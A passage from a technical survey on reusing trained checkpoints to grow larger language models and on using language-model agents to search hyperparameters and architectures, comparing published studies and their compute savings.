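Padding fills the new rows and columns with zeros, and the noise has a standard deviation of one over the square root of the width. The shrinking keeps the old weights from dominating, and the noise gives the new units nonzero weights to start from. The larger model starts with a higher loss than the checkpoint but returns to the checkpoint's loss within a few steps.

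Researchers widened GPT-2-style models to up to 1.2 billion weights and compared the result with training from scratch. Shrink-zero-perturb also beat Net2Net and a newer copying method, mostly early in training. When a model grew from 77 to 287 million weights, the loss at the first measurement was 3.14 with shrink-zero-perturb and 4.18 with the newer copying method, but the final losses were 1.67 and 1.69.

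Mallik and colleagues looked for the growth ratio (the number of weights in the large model divided by the number in the small one) beyond which training from scratch reaches as low a loss with the same compute. For a model with 287 million weights trained on 20 tokens per weight, they estimated this limit at about 12 after one sixth of training and 4.6 at the end, not counting the compute used to train the checkpoint. The final figure is rough, because resampling the data gave an average of 4.2 with a standard deviation of 2.2. With Net2Net, the limit was about 7.5 early on and 1 at the end. Net2Net had lost all its advantage by the time the learning rate had decayed, so a team that compared the runs early would have wrongly picked it over training from scratch.

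The recommended safe default is a ratio of 2, which needs only about 1.4 times the width. Gains were largest below 20 tokens per weight and faded with longer training. This is a serious restriction because many small models now train far longer. Hugging Face's 3-billion-weight model, for example, trained on about 3,700 tokens per weight.

Warm-started models also need new hyperparameters. In tests on small networks, reusing the small model's best settings unchanged worked worse the more the model grew, at least with shrink-zero-perturb. Rescaling them with the μP rules came close to the best settings from a dense search at the larger size. Without rescaling, searching for new settings could easily use up the compute that the checkpoint saved.

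### Choosing among widened starts

Even with the checkpoint and growth ratio fixed, there are many ways to fill in the new weights and optimizer averages. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (Unlu, 2026) compared six ways to start when doubling the width of a language model with 8.5 million weights. One was random, and four used exact copies with variations in the noise, the optimizer averages or the schedule. In the sixth, the old model occupied half of the new width and the other half started inactive.

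Unlu continued training for 16 or 128 steps and compared the average validation loss along the way. The plain exact copy won all six 16-step comparisons. It also won the three 128-step comparisons with a random data order and with dropout switching off a random tenth of the units at each step. The half-inactive start won the other three 128-step comparisons, which had a fixed data order and no dropout, by 0.031, 0.005 and 0.004, so the 16-step average picked the wrong winner in those three cases.

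One explanation is that dropout separates copies of the same unit by treating them differently, while copies trained without dropout tend to stay alike. Unlu can't confirm this, because the two conditions differed in both dropout and data order. The experiment is also tiny, and the last two margins are small enough to be noise.

How closely a start reproduces the old model's output is a poor guide to which start will win, because the exact copy and the half-inactive start both reproduce it almost perfectly. Choosing by this measure found the winner in seven of the 12 comparisons, while choosing by how far the predictions drift from the old model's during further training found it in ten. But choosing by drift gave different winners at 16 and at 128 steps from the same checkpoint. Unlu therefore seems to have measured drift over the same run whose result it was supposed to predict, in which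 case it saves no compute.

### Growing in the middle of a run

A team can also plan the growth from the start, so that the small model is simply the early part of one run. UpLoop, which Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, present, trains a model in four stages:

| Stage | Share of tokens | Layers with their own weights | Layers computed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 4 | 4 |
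| 2 | 13.4% | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 21.3% | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 55.7% | 16 | 20 |

Each growth step copies layers together with their Adam averages, and the learning rate follows the total number of tokens without restarting. In the last stage, the model runs its four middle layers twice with the same weights. On average, it computes 16 layers per token, the same as an ordinary 16-layer model. Stopping at 16 layers would save about 14% of the layer compute, or 9 of 64 GPU-hours, but Liang and colleagues use that compute to repeat the four middle layers.

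With equal tokens and compute, the loss fell from 2.78 to 2.74 at 370 million weights and from 2.43 to 2.40 at 1.3 billion. The average score on 22 tests rose from 22.99 to 27.52 at the larger size, but more than half of that gain came from two tests that ask for the value of a variable after a list of assignments. The trained model also needs about 1.2 times as much compute per token at inference.

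Growth may account for most of the improvement in loss. At 370 million weights, a model that grew in depth without repeating layers, and used the saved compute to train on 20% more tokens, reached a loss of 2.75. The remaining 0.01 difference is close to the seed noise of 0.008 in the 300-million-weight model mentioned earlier, and each method had only one seed.

UpLoop's gains appeared at 100 tokens per weight, well above the range in which Mallik and colleagues recommend growth. This is likely because the methods differ in several ways, including whether they grow depth or width, and because UpLoop grows its small models when they are still far from fully trained.

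### Turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts

Upcycling turns a trained ordinary ("dense") model into a mixture of experts, in which a small network called the router selects the experts for each token. It copies each Transformer layer's attention weights once and its feed-forward weights once per expert, and gives the router random weights. All the experts are identical at first, so the output doesn't depend on which ones the router selects, and the new model starts with the old model's loss. Training then has to make the experts different.

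With eight experts, of which two process each token, the new model stores about 6.25 times as many weights as the dense one but uses only 1.75 times as many per token. Liew and colleagues trained such models from dense ones with 15 million to 1 billion weights and fitted the final loss as

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \ln D_1} + B\,N^{-\beta} + E$$

Here $D_1$ is the number of tokens in the dense model's training, $D_2$ the number after upcycling, and $N$ the number of weights in the dense model. The term $\alpha_3 \ln D_1$ makes later tokens less useful when the dense model has already trained for longer. The fitted exponents are $\alpha_1 = 0.043$, $\alpha_2 = 0.085$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.0008$. For a dense model with 1 billion weights, the published fits give these losses:

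| Tokens after upcycling | Dense model saw 1 billion tokens | Dense model saw 100 billion tokens | Mixture of experts from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.29 |
| 100 billion | 2.18 | 2.07 | 2.05 |

Training on ten times more tokens lowers the loss by 0.24 from scratch, by 0.20 after a short first stage and by 0.17 after a long one. Starting from the well-trained dense model gives a useful lead at 10 billion tokens, but the lead is gone by 100 billion. The difference between 2.07 and 2.05 is about as large as the error of the fit.

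Liew and colleagues also compute a break-even number of tokens, assuming that the dense model trained on as many tokens as the upcycled one. Above that number, a mixture of experts trained from scratch for only as long as the second stage does better than the upcycled model, even though the comparison leaves out the first stage's compute. By their formula, the break-even number is about 25 billion tokens for a dense model with 100 million weights, 4 billion for one with 1 billion, and 1.2 billion for one with 7 billion, a size they did not train. They suggest that this dependence on size and earlier training explains why one research group found upcycling very efficient and another found it slower than starting over.

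The upcycling formula is unreliable for short second stages. The fit for dense models predicts a loss of 2.12 for a 1-billion-weight model trained on 368 billion tokens. The upcycling formula predicts a higher loss, 2.27, after 4 billion more tokens, although upcycling begins at the dense model's loss. A team that wants to convert a heavily trained model with little further compute should therefore base its estimates on a trial, not on this formula.

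### Heavily trained models gain less

Liew and Kato found the same pattern in models without mixture-of-experts layers. In over 450 runs, they either enlarged a trained model or continued training it on code or mathematics. A longer first stage lowered the loss at the start of the second stage but reduced how much each further token helped. A formula that included an interaction between the two stages fitted better than the alternatives in all eight set-ups they compared.

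Researchers doubled a model with 500 million weights by stacking layers, then trained it further in a second stage. When that stage was short, the stacked model beat a model of the larger size trained from scratch, but with more tokens the model trained from scratch overtook it. The researchers suggest fitting both curves and switching to training from scratch where the curves cross. Models that had been trained heavily before stacking also had larger gradients in the second stage. This may mean that their weights sit in a steep region where training makes slow progress, though the evidence is only a correlation.

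The law also predicts that a lightly trained model will eventually become a better starting point than a heavily trained one. Liew and Kato looked for this by growing a model with 15 million weights and training it on up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. They provide good evidence that extra training of the starting model has diminishing returns, but not that it ever makes the final result worse.

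A long-trained checkpoint is therefore not always the best one to branch from. If later tokens change the model little, differences between the second-stage candidates may also shrink, and telling them apart would then take more repeated runs.

### From 2 billion to 120 billion weights

The most extreme recent example is a family of models that Shravan (2026) describes in *Reversible Foundations*. It starts with a dense model of 1.78 billion weights, which is expanded into a mixture of experts with 5 billion, then 9 billion and finally about 119 billion weights, each stage starting from the previous one's weights. The largest model has 460 experts and sends each token to 12 of them, so only 5.93 billion weights (5%) are active for each token. Every stage ran on a single machine with eight GPUs.

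In the last step, the experts' weights stay compressed, and training adjusts 2.26 billion weights in small add-on matrices called adapters, instead of 119 billion weights. This cuts the memory for the experts' optimizer averages by a factor of about 45, and the model would not have fitted on the machine otherwise.

Shravan also reports that periodically merging the adapters into the main weights and starting new ones worked in experiments below 1 billion weights, but training diverged at 120 billion, and the final model does not use this method. Other mistakes in growing the model produced plausible losses and checkpoints, so ordinary checks did not catch them.

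The report gives losses on held-out data but no benchmark scores, and it has no model of the same size trained from scratch for comparison. It is evidence that one machine can train a lineage of models this far, but not reliable evidence of how much compute growing the model saved.

### Whether the old checkpoint is free

The measured savings from growing a smaller checkpoint into a larger model depend heavily on whether the compute that trained the checkpoint counts. A model half the size, trained on the same number of tokens per weight, takes a quarter of the compute, because it has half the weights and sees half the tokens. If training the full-size model from scratch takes 64 GPU-hours, training the half-size model takes 16. If the grown model then reaches the same loss in 52 GPU-hours, growth saves 12 GPU-hours when the checkpoint's training is excluded, but uses 4 more than training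 from scratch when it is included.

Mallik and colleagues leave the compute used to train the starting model out of their main results, because people who download a published model often don't know how much went into it. When they included it, the largest useful growth ratio at the end of training fell from 4.6 to 1 for the 287-million-weight model, so growth no longer had any advantage. Liew and colleagues similarly found that without an existing dense model to upcycle, it is better to use the whole compute budget to train a single model from scratch.

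Whether to count the compute used to train the existing checkpoint depends on the question. A team that already has the checkpoint can't get that compute back, so it should compare only the compute each option still needs. A claim that growing a model is a more efficient way to train has to include every stage, as UpLoop's comparison does. Some published figures are hard to use because it is unclear whether they include the earlier training. For example, Shravan cites a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen team, grown from a 1.8-billion-weight model, that matched a 7-billion-weight model with about a quarter of the training compute. The saving is smaller if that quarter leaves out the smaller model's training.

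Reusing a checkpoint across several runs can determine whether it saves compute. If eight candidates for the larger model start from the same 16-GPU-hour checkpoint, each accounts for 2 GPU-hours of its training. The run in the example then takes 54 GPU-hours, 10 fewer than from scratch. This saving is useful only if the shared checkpoint hasn't biased the choice among the eight.

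## Language-model agents as the search algorithm

Unlike the surrogate methods, a language model isn't confined to a predefined search space, because it can write new training code. It also starts with some knowledge of what tends to work, because its training data included papers and code on the subject. An agent that uses a language model as its search algorithm runs a simple loop:

1. Give the model the results so far and, usually, the current training code.
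2. Have the model propose a change, either new values for listed hyperparameters or an edited version of the code.
3. Train a network with the change and measure its validation loss.
4. Keep the change if the loss improved, otherwise undo it, and return to step 1.

### Autoresearch

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small version of this loop, called autoresearch, in early 2026. The agent may edit only the file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. A separate file prepares the data and measures the loss, so the agent can't improve its score by changing the test. A third file holds the researcher's instructions in plain English. Every run trains for five minutes on one GPU, so a larger model has to reach a lower loss in fewer training steps. The score is the validation loss in bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the size of the model's vocabulary.

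Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for two days, in which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. According to *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a post on the blog gu-log, the model had 12 layers, and the changes also worked on a 24-layer version. They cut the training time needed to beat the score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on the CORE benchmark from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. The rules of the leaderboard for this training time, hosted on Mintlify, require a change to work at more than one model depth.

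If the 20 changes contributed equally, each cut the training time by about 0.6%, which is probably too little to distinguish from noise in a single short run. The test on the larger model therefore confirms that the changes help as a set, but some of them may do nothing. Testing them together is still a reasonable use of compute if the aim is a better recipe.

Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round brought the time down from 1.8 to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in another project, modded-nanogpt, and it produced new architecture code as well as tuning changes. Some of the new code helped. An ordinary tuning tool could not have found the architecture changes, but the agent took its ideas from a project that people had already built.

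These reports compare the agent's recipe with the one it started from, not with what another search method would have found using the same number of runs.

### Against ordinary tuning methods

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, giving nine methods 24 GPU-hours each on the autoresearch task and repeating every search with three seeds. Most methods need a fixed search space, so they extracted 14 constants from the training file, such as the number of layers, the batch size and four learning rates, and set a range for each by hand.

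Four methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC. Two more were versions of LLAMBO, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024. LLAMBO keeps the loop of Bayesian optimization but replaces the usual Gaussian process with a language model, which predicts each candidate's result from a text description of past runs. The other three were an agent that sets the 14 constants, an agent that rewrites the training file, and a hybrid called Centaur. The language-model methods used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and the researchers repeated the file-rewriting agent and Centaur with stronger models.

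| Method | Best loss, in bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory | Trials that fit in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% | 282 |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% | 284 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% | 282 |
| Code editing, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% | 287 |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% | 276 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% | 282 |
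| Code editing, Qwen | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% | 285 |
| LLAMBO, as in the original paper | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% | 258 |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% | 250 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% | 245 |
| Setting the 14 constants, Qwen | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% | 286 |

The starting recipe scored about 0.991. TPE and Claude Opus 4.6 editing code are tied, since TPE was ahead by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard error of the difference. Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, or 2.2 standard errors. With three seeds on each side, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

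The agent that could only set the 14 constants did worse than random search and hardly improved on the starting recipe, because it changed them too little from one candidate to the next. With each hyperparameter's range scaled to length 1, the average distance between consecutive candidates was 0.06, against 0.41 for TPE.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding out-of-memory crashes mattered more than trying diverse candidates. But the crashes used little compute, because a run that doesn't fit in memory fails within 30 seconds. Random search still completed about 250 runs, compared with TPE's 282. A high crash rate mainly suggests that the method isn't learning from its results. The original LLAMBO's runs crashed almost as often as random search's, although it had access to every failure. The Optuna version hides failed trials from the language model, so its 61% crash rate is weak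 evidence about what language models can learn.

The comparison excludes the time the language model spends writing proposals. The code-editing agent could write up to 16,384 tokens per proposal, which would take 2.7 minutes at 100 tokens per second, more than half the length of the training run. The delay wouldn't matter for runs of 64 GPU-hours.

Code editing also depended on the strength of the model. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen stayed at 0.9910, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote code that failed in 87 to 94% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did about as well as the larger Qwen, and only Claude Opus 4.6 caught up with the classical methods. The ranking on this task may already have changed, because the gap to TPE was only 0.0002 and Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in *TasteVal*, is newer than any model in this comparison.

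### Sharing the optimizer's state

Centaur pairs a language model with CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a normal distribution and moves that distribution towards the best results. CMA-ES proposes a candidate on every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal along with the distribution's mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best candidates and the last 20 results. It may then replace the proposal, and it did so at least 95% of the time. CMA-ES learns from all the results, including those of the language model's candidates.

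In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch size to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware, switched every layer to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and raised one of the learning rates. The trial gave the best result of that search so far. CMA-ES receives only scores, so it has no information that 64 suits the hardware better than 61.

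The language model's proposals were not clearly better on average. In the same search, 6 of its 88 proposals (7%) set a new best, compared with 18 of 187 (10%) from CMA-ES. The benefit may come from an occasional informed proposal redirecting the distribution that CMA-ES samples from. With Qwen, Centaur's results also varied much less between seeds than those of CMA-ES alone.

Giving the language model more control made results worse. When it made 80% of the proposals, the loss rose to 0.9849 with the small Qwen model and 0.9902 with the larger one. At 10%, the small model reached 0.9744, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at 30%. Those ablations had two seeds each, too few to determine the best share, but a hybrid seems to get most of its gain without a strong model.

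### Five tries instead of 300

Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *AgentHPOBench*. They built 30 tasks from 30 public research repositories, in areas from computer vision to reinforcement learning. Each task starts with a baseline run. The agent then has five tries to improve on it, each with about 10% of the original training budget, and may change only listed hyperparameters. After each try, it sees the metrics and logs.

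The score for a task is the last run's gain over the baseline, divided by the gap between the baseline and the result reported in the repository or its paper. Huai and colleagues limit the score to between −1 and 1. A score of 0 means no change from the baseline, and 1 means matching the reported result.

| Method | Average score | Tasks where the last run beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 77% |
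| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60% |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 46% |
| Random search | −0.034 | 49% |
| TPE | −0.113 | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 ran each task only once, while the others ran each with three seeds. Results also varied widely by area. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.88 on the two graph-learning tasks and 0.12 on the four tasks with large language models, where random search scored −0.29. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall average rose to 0.472 with the full training budget.

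### Why the two studies disagree

Five trials are too few for a surrogate model to learn from. Optuna's TPE runs its first ten trials at random by default, so with five trials it is random search. In the autoresearch comparison, TPE had about 300 trials.

The scoring rule also matters. Ferreira and colleagues report the best run of each search, which is the one a person tuning a model would use, while Huai and colleagues report the last. When a method explores, its last run is not necessarily its best. Random search's last run beat the baseline 49% of the time. If every run on every task had that chance, the best of five would beat the baseline 97% of the time. The true figure is lower because some baselines are harder to beat than others. Still, under best-run scoring no method's average improvement over the baseline could be negative, since it could always return the baseline. Agents would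 also score higher under best-run scoring, though they would probably gain less than random search because they tend to refine what has already worked.

The agents also had a task description and the logs, while the classical methods received only settings and scores. Huai and colleagues tested part of this advantage by hiding the results of Qwen3-32B's own tries from it. Its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, which is still above random search. About half of its lead over random search therefore came from knowledge it had after the baseline run. Some of that knowledge may be memorized published settings, which would help less with a new idea.

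Searches of intermediate length fit this explanation. In Yitao Li (2026), *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 tuned 12 settings of a model that predicts income from census data. After about 13 evaluations, the agent averaged 0.9314 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After 50 evaluations, TPE reached 0.9301 and CMA-ES reached 0.9317. Most of the agent's gain came in the first round, and all its searches ended in the same conventional region. CMA-ES found an unusual setting that no agent tried. The evaluation counts can't be used to calculate a saving, because CMA-ES may have reached its best score well before its last evaluation.

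On an image-classification task from the same study, 60% of random search's trials and 33% of SMAC's failed, with accuracy below 15%, while none of the agent's roughly 25 evaluations did. Avoiding such failures matters most when few runs are available. Random search still reached 85.5% accuracy after 30 trials, slightly above the 85.2% average of the agent's three searches, which used about eight evaluations each.

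The choice of method then depends largely on the compute per run. At 64 GPU-hours each, five runs take 320 GPU-hours and 300 runs take 19,200. A team tuning at full scale can therefore run only a few trials, as in *AgentHPOBench*, where prior knowledge matters most. With five-minute proxies it can run 300 trials, and TPE or a hybrid is the safer choice for ordinary hyperparameters.

### Training an agent on small experiments

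If prior knowledge helps with expensive runs, a team can try to train it into the agent. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) collected the results of past experiments that had used more than a million GPU-hours. The experiments covered model architecture, pretraining hyperparameters, reinforcement-learning settings and the mixture of training data. The results are stored in a lookup table, so the agent gets the outcome of a proposed setting within seconds, without a new training run.

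Training has two stages. In both, the agent sees the best settings from small experiments and has to find good ones for medium-sized experiments. The first stage fine-tunes it on sequences of tries that ended at the best setting. When the agent never found that setting, Guo and colleagues gave it the answer and had it complete one of its failed sequences. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls as the agent's proposals get further from the best setting. Rewarding all the proposals, not just the best one, discourages lucky guesses.

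At test time the agent sees the medium-sized experiments and gets one to five tries at large ones, with up to 7 billion weights or 20 billion tokens. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced the average regret of a model with 4 billion weights from 0.247 to 0.035, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 0.144 and reinforcement learning alone to 0.190. Reasoning models without this training, such as GPT-5, stayed above 0.25 on the pretraining and reinforcement-learning tasks.

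In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the best learning rate had been 0.00195 for a model with 268 million weights and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. Asked about a model with 536 million weights and ten times as many tokens, the untrained agent chose 0.0055, the highest rate available. The trained agent chose 0.00195, and its result was 0.67% better. But the trend in model size points to a rate below 0.00069. The trained agent justified going higher by saying that more tokens allow a slightly higher rate, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that at a fixed batch size the best rate falls as runs get longer. The agent avoided a bad choice without learning how the best rate changes with model size and run length. Settings scaled with μP or a fitted power law would have been a harder baseline than the ones in the paper.

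Extrapolating from a small number of test tasks, Guo and colleagues estimate that the method would use 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours over 30 tasks than searching from scratch each time. The saving depends on spreading the compute for the initial experiments over many later tasks, so a team with only one or two models to configure would probably use more compute than it saved.

### Architecture search or tuning

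Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, concludes that two language-model agents did architecture search rather than just tuning hyperparameters. The agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out 10,469 experiments over 27 days on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Each candidate combined a pretrained network that extracts features from the frames (the backbone) with a smaller network that processes the sequence (the encoder). In 838 of the later experiments, the combination of backbone and encoder accounted for 94% of the variance in scores, and all other settings for 6%.

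That figure measures how much the architectures differed in quality, not how the agents searched. It fell to 50% when Li took an equal number of experiments from each combination. The figure also reflects how bad some backbones were. The weakest scored at most 0.556, compared with 0.9245 for V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video. Among the V-JEPA 2 experiments, the choice of encoder accounted for only 3.5% of the variance.

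The decision that mattered was therefore which of the six backbones in Li's search space to use. The agents spent about ten days on image backbones before they first proposed V-JEPA 2, which a random draw from the six would pick about one time in six. They went beyond the list once, by combining the features of three backbones, and the best of those candidates ranked tenth.

Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached 0.985 and random search 0.965. This margin deserves little weight because Li counts the agents' experiments only from the last bug fix, when they already had the results of more than 7,000 earlier experiments to learn from, while random search started with none. Both scores are also well above the 0.9245 that Li gives as the campaign's best validation score, so they must come from a different evaluation.

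Bugs affected about 8,975 of the experiments, or 86%. One made the program evaluate models on the wrong data. Another made it ignore the agents' choice of loss function, so for a time the agents compared settings that had no effect. People eventually found the bugs. If the affected runs used an average amount of compute, about 2,800 of the campaign's 3,227 GPU-hours went into unreliable results, far more than a better search method could have saved.

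### Keeping one line of work or several

Autoresearch keeps a change only if it improves the score, a rule called greedy acceptance. Greedy search can get stuck at a recipe that no single change improves, even though a different recipe would be better. Simulated annealing guards against this by sometimes accepting a worse result, but less often as the search goes on. Another safeguard is to run several agents in parallel with different instructions.

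In Yitao Li's tests, neither annealing nor running three agents in parallel helped. On the census task, greedy acceptance averaged 0.9314 after about 13 evaluations, while annealing and parallel agents both averaged 0.9313, after 28 and 33 evaluations respectively. On a cancer-diagnosis task, greedy acceptance reached 95.9% accuracy and annealing 94.1%, but with 114 test cases the difference is about two patients. Li argues that the language model proposes candidates from one narrow, conventional region, so accepting worse results uses extra evaluations without reaching a second good region. That seems plausible for tuning familiar models, but Li notes that it may not hold where the language model's prior knowledge is weaker.

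Research questions with several competing explanations are a different case. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, keep a tree of written research plans, some already tested and some not. At each step the system either has a coding agent carry out an untested plan or has a second agent write up to three variations on a tested one. It picks a branch with a probability proportional to $Q^{\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the branch's average score so far and

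$$\alpha = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{r},\,10\right)$$

with $r$ the share of the budget that remains. Suppose two branches have average scores of 0.8 and 0.6. At the start, $\alpha$ is 1 and the better branch gets 57% of the choices. With half the budget left it gets 64%, and with a tenth left, 95%. The system thus explores early, while there is still time to use what it learns, and concentrates on the best branch at the end.

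On 12 tasks in which agents try to rediscover known AI research findings, PrimeScientist averaged a score of 0.774, and the autoresearch loop averaged 0.702 with the same token budget. PrimeScientist made an average of 13.3 attempts per task and autoresearch made 27. Much of the lead comes from one task, without which the scores are 0.753 and 0.727. Each method ran once per task. When Yu and colleagues ran six optimization tasks three times each with a smaller model, both methods averaged 0.436, and PrimeScientist made 24% fewer attempts.

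Changing only the rule for picking branches gave a smaller and less certain gain. The average score on eight tasks was 0.598 with the rule above, 0.563 when the system always picked the best branch, and 0.546 when it picked at random, again with one search each. This is some evidence against purely greedy selection in open-ended research, but it is far from decisive.

Yu and colleagues budget tokens, not GPU-hours, so their result doesn't directly show how much compute is saved. If an attempt takes only minutes of GPU time, planning tokens add significantly to the compute used. If it takes 64 GPU-hours, the compute for planning is negligible, and it makes sense to put much more effort into choosing the plan than these experiments did.

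## Predicting results without running the experiment

An agent can write a training script in minutes, so if each run takes 64 GPU-hours, it can write many drafts for every one it runs. A simple approach is to rank the drafts with a language model, using their descriptions or code, then run only the top one and add its result to the material for the next round. The ranking serves as a surrogate model but doesn't need a predefined search space.

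### What a ranking is worth

Suppose the true gains of the drafts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with them. If predictions and gains are jointly normal, a draft whose prediction lies $z$ standard deviations above the average prediction has an expected gain of $\rho\sigma z$ over the average draft. The top-ranked of $N$ independent drafts lies on average $m(N)$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Running it therefore yields, on average,

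$$\text{gain over an average draft} \approx \rho\,\sigma\,m(N)$$

The value of $m$ is 1.54 for 10 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With $\sigma = 0.010$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the top-ranked draft lowers the loss by 0.009, 0.015 and 0.019 respectively. Ranking 100 drafts and running only the top one therefore lowers the loss about as much as running ten random drafts in full and keeping the best.

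A team that can afford a few runs should run several of the top drafts. These are the expected gains for the 64 candidates of the running example, again with $\rho = 0.6$ and little seed noise:

| Choice | GPU-hours | Gain over an average draft |
|---|---|---|
| Run one at random | 64 | 0 |
| Rank all, run the top one | 64 | 1.41σ |
| Run four at random, keep the best | 256 | 1.03σ |
| Rank all, run the top four, keep the best | 256 | 2.0σ |
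| Run all 64, keep the best | 4,096 | 2.34σ |

The gain is relative to the average draft, which may be worse than the baseline. If the average draft raises the loss by 0.015, the top pick of 100 only matches the baseline. Drafts from one language model also tend to resemble each other, so a thousand of them may contain far fewer independent ideas. The normality assumption matters most when $N$ is large. If the predictor overrates a certain kind of bad draft, a larger pool contains more of them, and one is more likely to be ranked first.

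Many studies report how often a predictor picks the better of two candidates, not a correlation. Under the same assumption, an accuracy of $p$ corresponds to

$$\rho = \sin\!\left(\pi\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\right)$$

so 60% means a correlation of 0.31, 70% means 0.59 and 80% means 0.81. More drafts are a poor substitute for accuracy. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, calculate with a similar normal model that a judge with 61.5% accuracy needs 907 candidates to match one with 79.4% accuracy that sees eight.

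### Research preference models

Foster and colleagues tested this kind of selection on an agent that keeps a tree of programs and repeatedly modifies the best one. At each step, their version writes 15 modifications instead of one. A language model compares the modifications in a pairwise knockout tournament, with earlier programs and their scores as context. Foster and colleagues rank the modifications because they found that language models are unreliable at forecasting scores. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, both wrote and judged the modifications.

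The test covered 20 tasks from published machine-learning research on text and tables, with ten seeds per task and 24 hours on one GPU for each search. A score of 0 is the worst result any agent reached, and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chooses among 15 drafts | Average score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Reasoning about code and past results | 0.711 | 14.9 |
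| Reasoning plus small pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Oracle: run all 15, keep the best on validation data | 0.748 | |

The oracle is an upper bound rather than a usable method, because the clock counted only the run of the draft it chose. Both real methods reached the unguided agent's final score in less than two-thirds of the time. The clock also left out the language model's computation. For the method without pilots, this took only 0.66 hours per search, and including it lowers the score from 0.711 to 0.708. The evidence for a gain is fairly weak, since a randomly chosen run of either method beats a randomly chosen unguided run on the same task about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals start just above 50%.

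In the pilots, an agent has about five minutes on the GPU to run reduced versions of the drafts, for example with fewer epochs or part of the data. This time comes out of the same 24 hours, so the search finishes fewer full runs and its score rises more slowly at first. If a full run takes 20 minutes, a five-minute pilot makes each step a quarter longer. Choosing better drafts makes up for this only later in the search. With 64-GPU-hour runs the delay would be negligible, but five minutes of training would also be a much weaker guide to the final result.

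Foster and colleagues measured the accuracy of the choices separately, on 1,000 pairs of drafts from image, video and audio tasks. GPT-5 picked the better draft in 64.7% of pairs by reasoning alone and in 78.5% with five-minute pilots. Accuracy rose to 82.8% with 30-minute pilots and only to 84.0% with four-hour pilots. Pilots without the learning-rate schedule or the data augmentation were much less accurate.

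The formula converts accuracies of 64.7% and 78.5% to correlations of 0.44 and 0.78, so the two methods should gain 44% and 78% as much per choice as a perfect choice would. In the full searches, they closed 42% and 70% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. This close agreement must be partly luck, since the searches used a different language model and different tasks.

### Research world models

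Wang, Liu and colleagues use a language model to predict the gain from a proposed code change. The model receives the code change, a description of the research environment (the reference model, data, budget and test) and, in some conditions, records of past experiments. It returns its median estimate of the gain. Its weights stay fixed, so the records affect its estimate only as text in its input. The researchers call this a research world model and used Claude Opus 5 for most tests.

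The 2,653 records come from nine environments. Six involve pretraining models with roughly 100 to 190 million weights, two involve later training of larger models, and one involves the speed of a finished model. The main measure was the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains on experiments the predicting model had not seen. In five environments, using records from the same environment raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five pretraining environments, using records from the other four raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

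Simple statistical methods predicted less accurately from the same records when those came from other environments. Nearest-neighbour prediction, which takes the median gain of the most similar past experiments, reached a correlation of only 0.36, and a penalized linear regression reached 0.25. One experiment with the Muon optimizer shows why. The nearest-neighbour method predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte because most similar changes had helped in other environments. But the target recipe already used Muon, and this variant made it worse by 0.036. Using the recipe's description and no records, the language model predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

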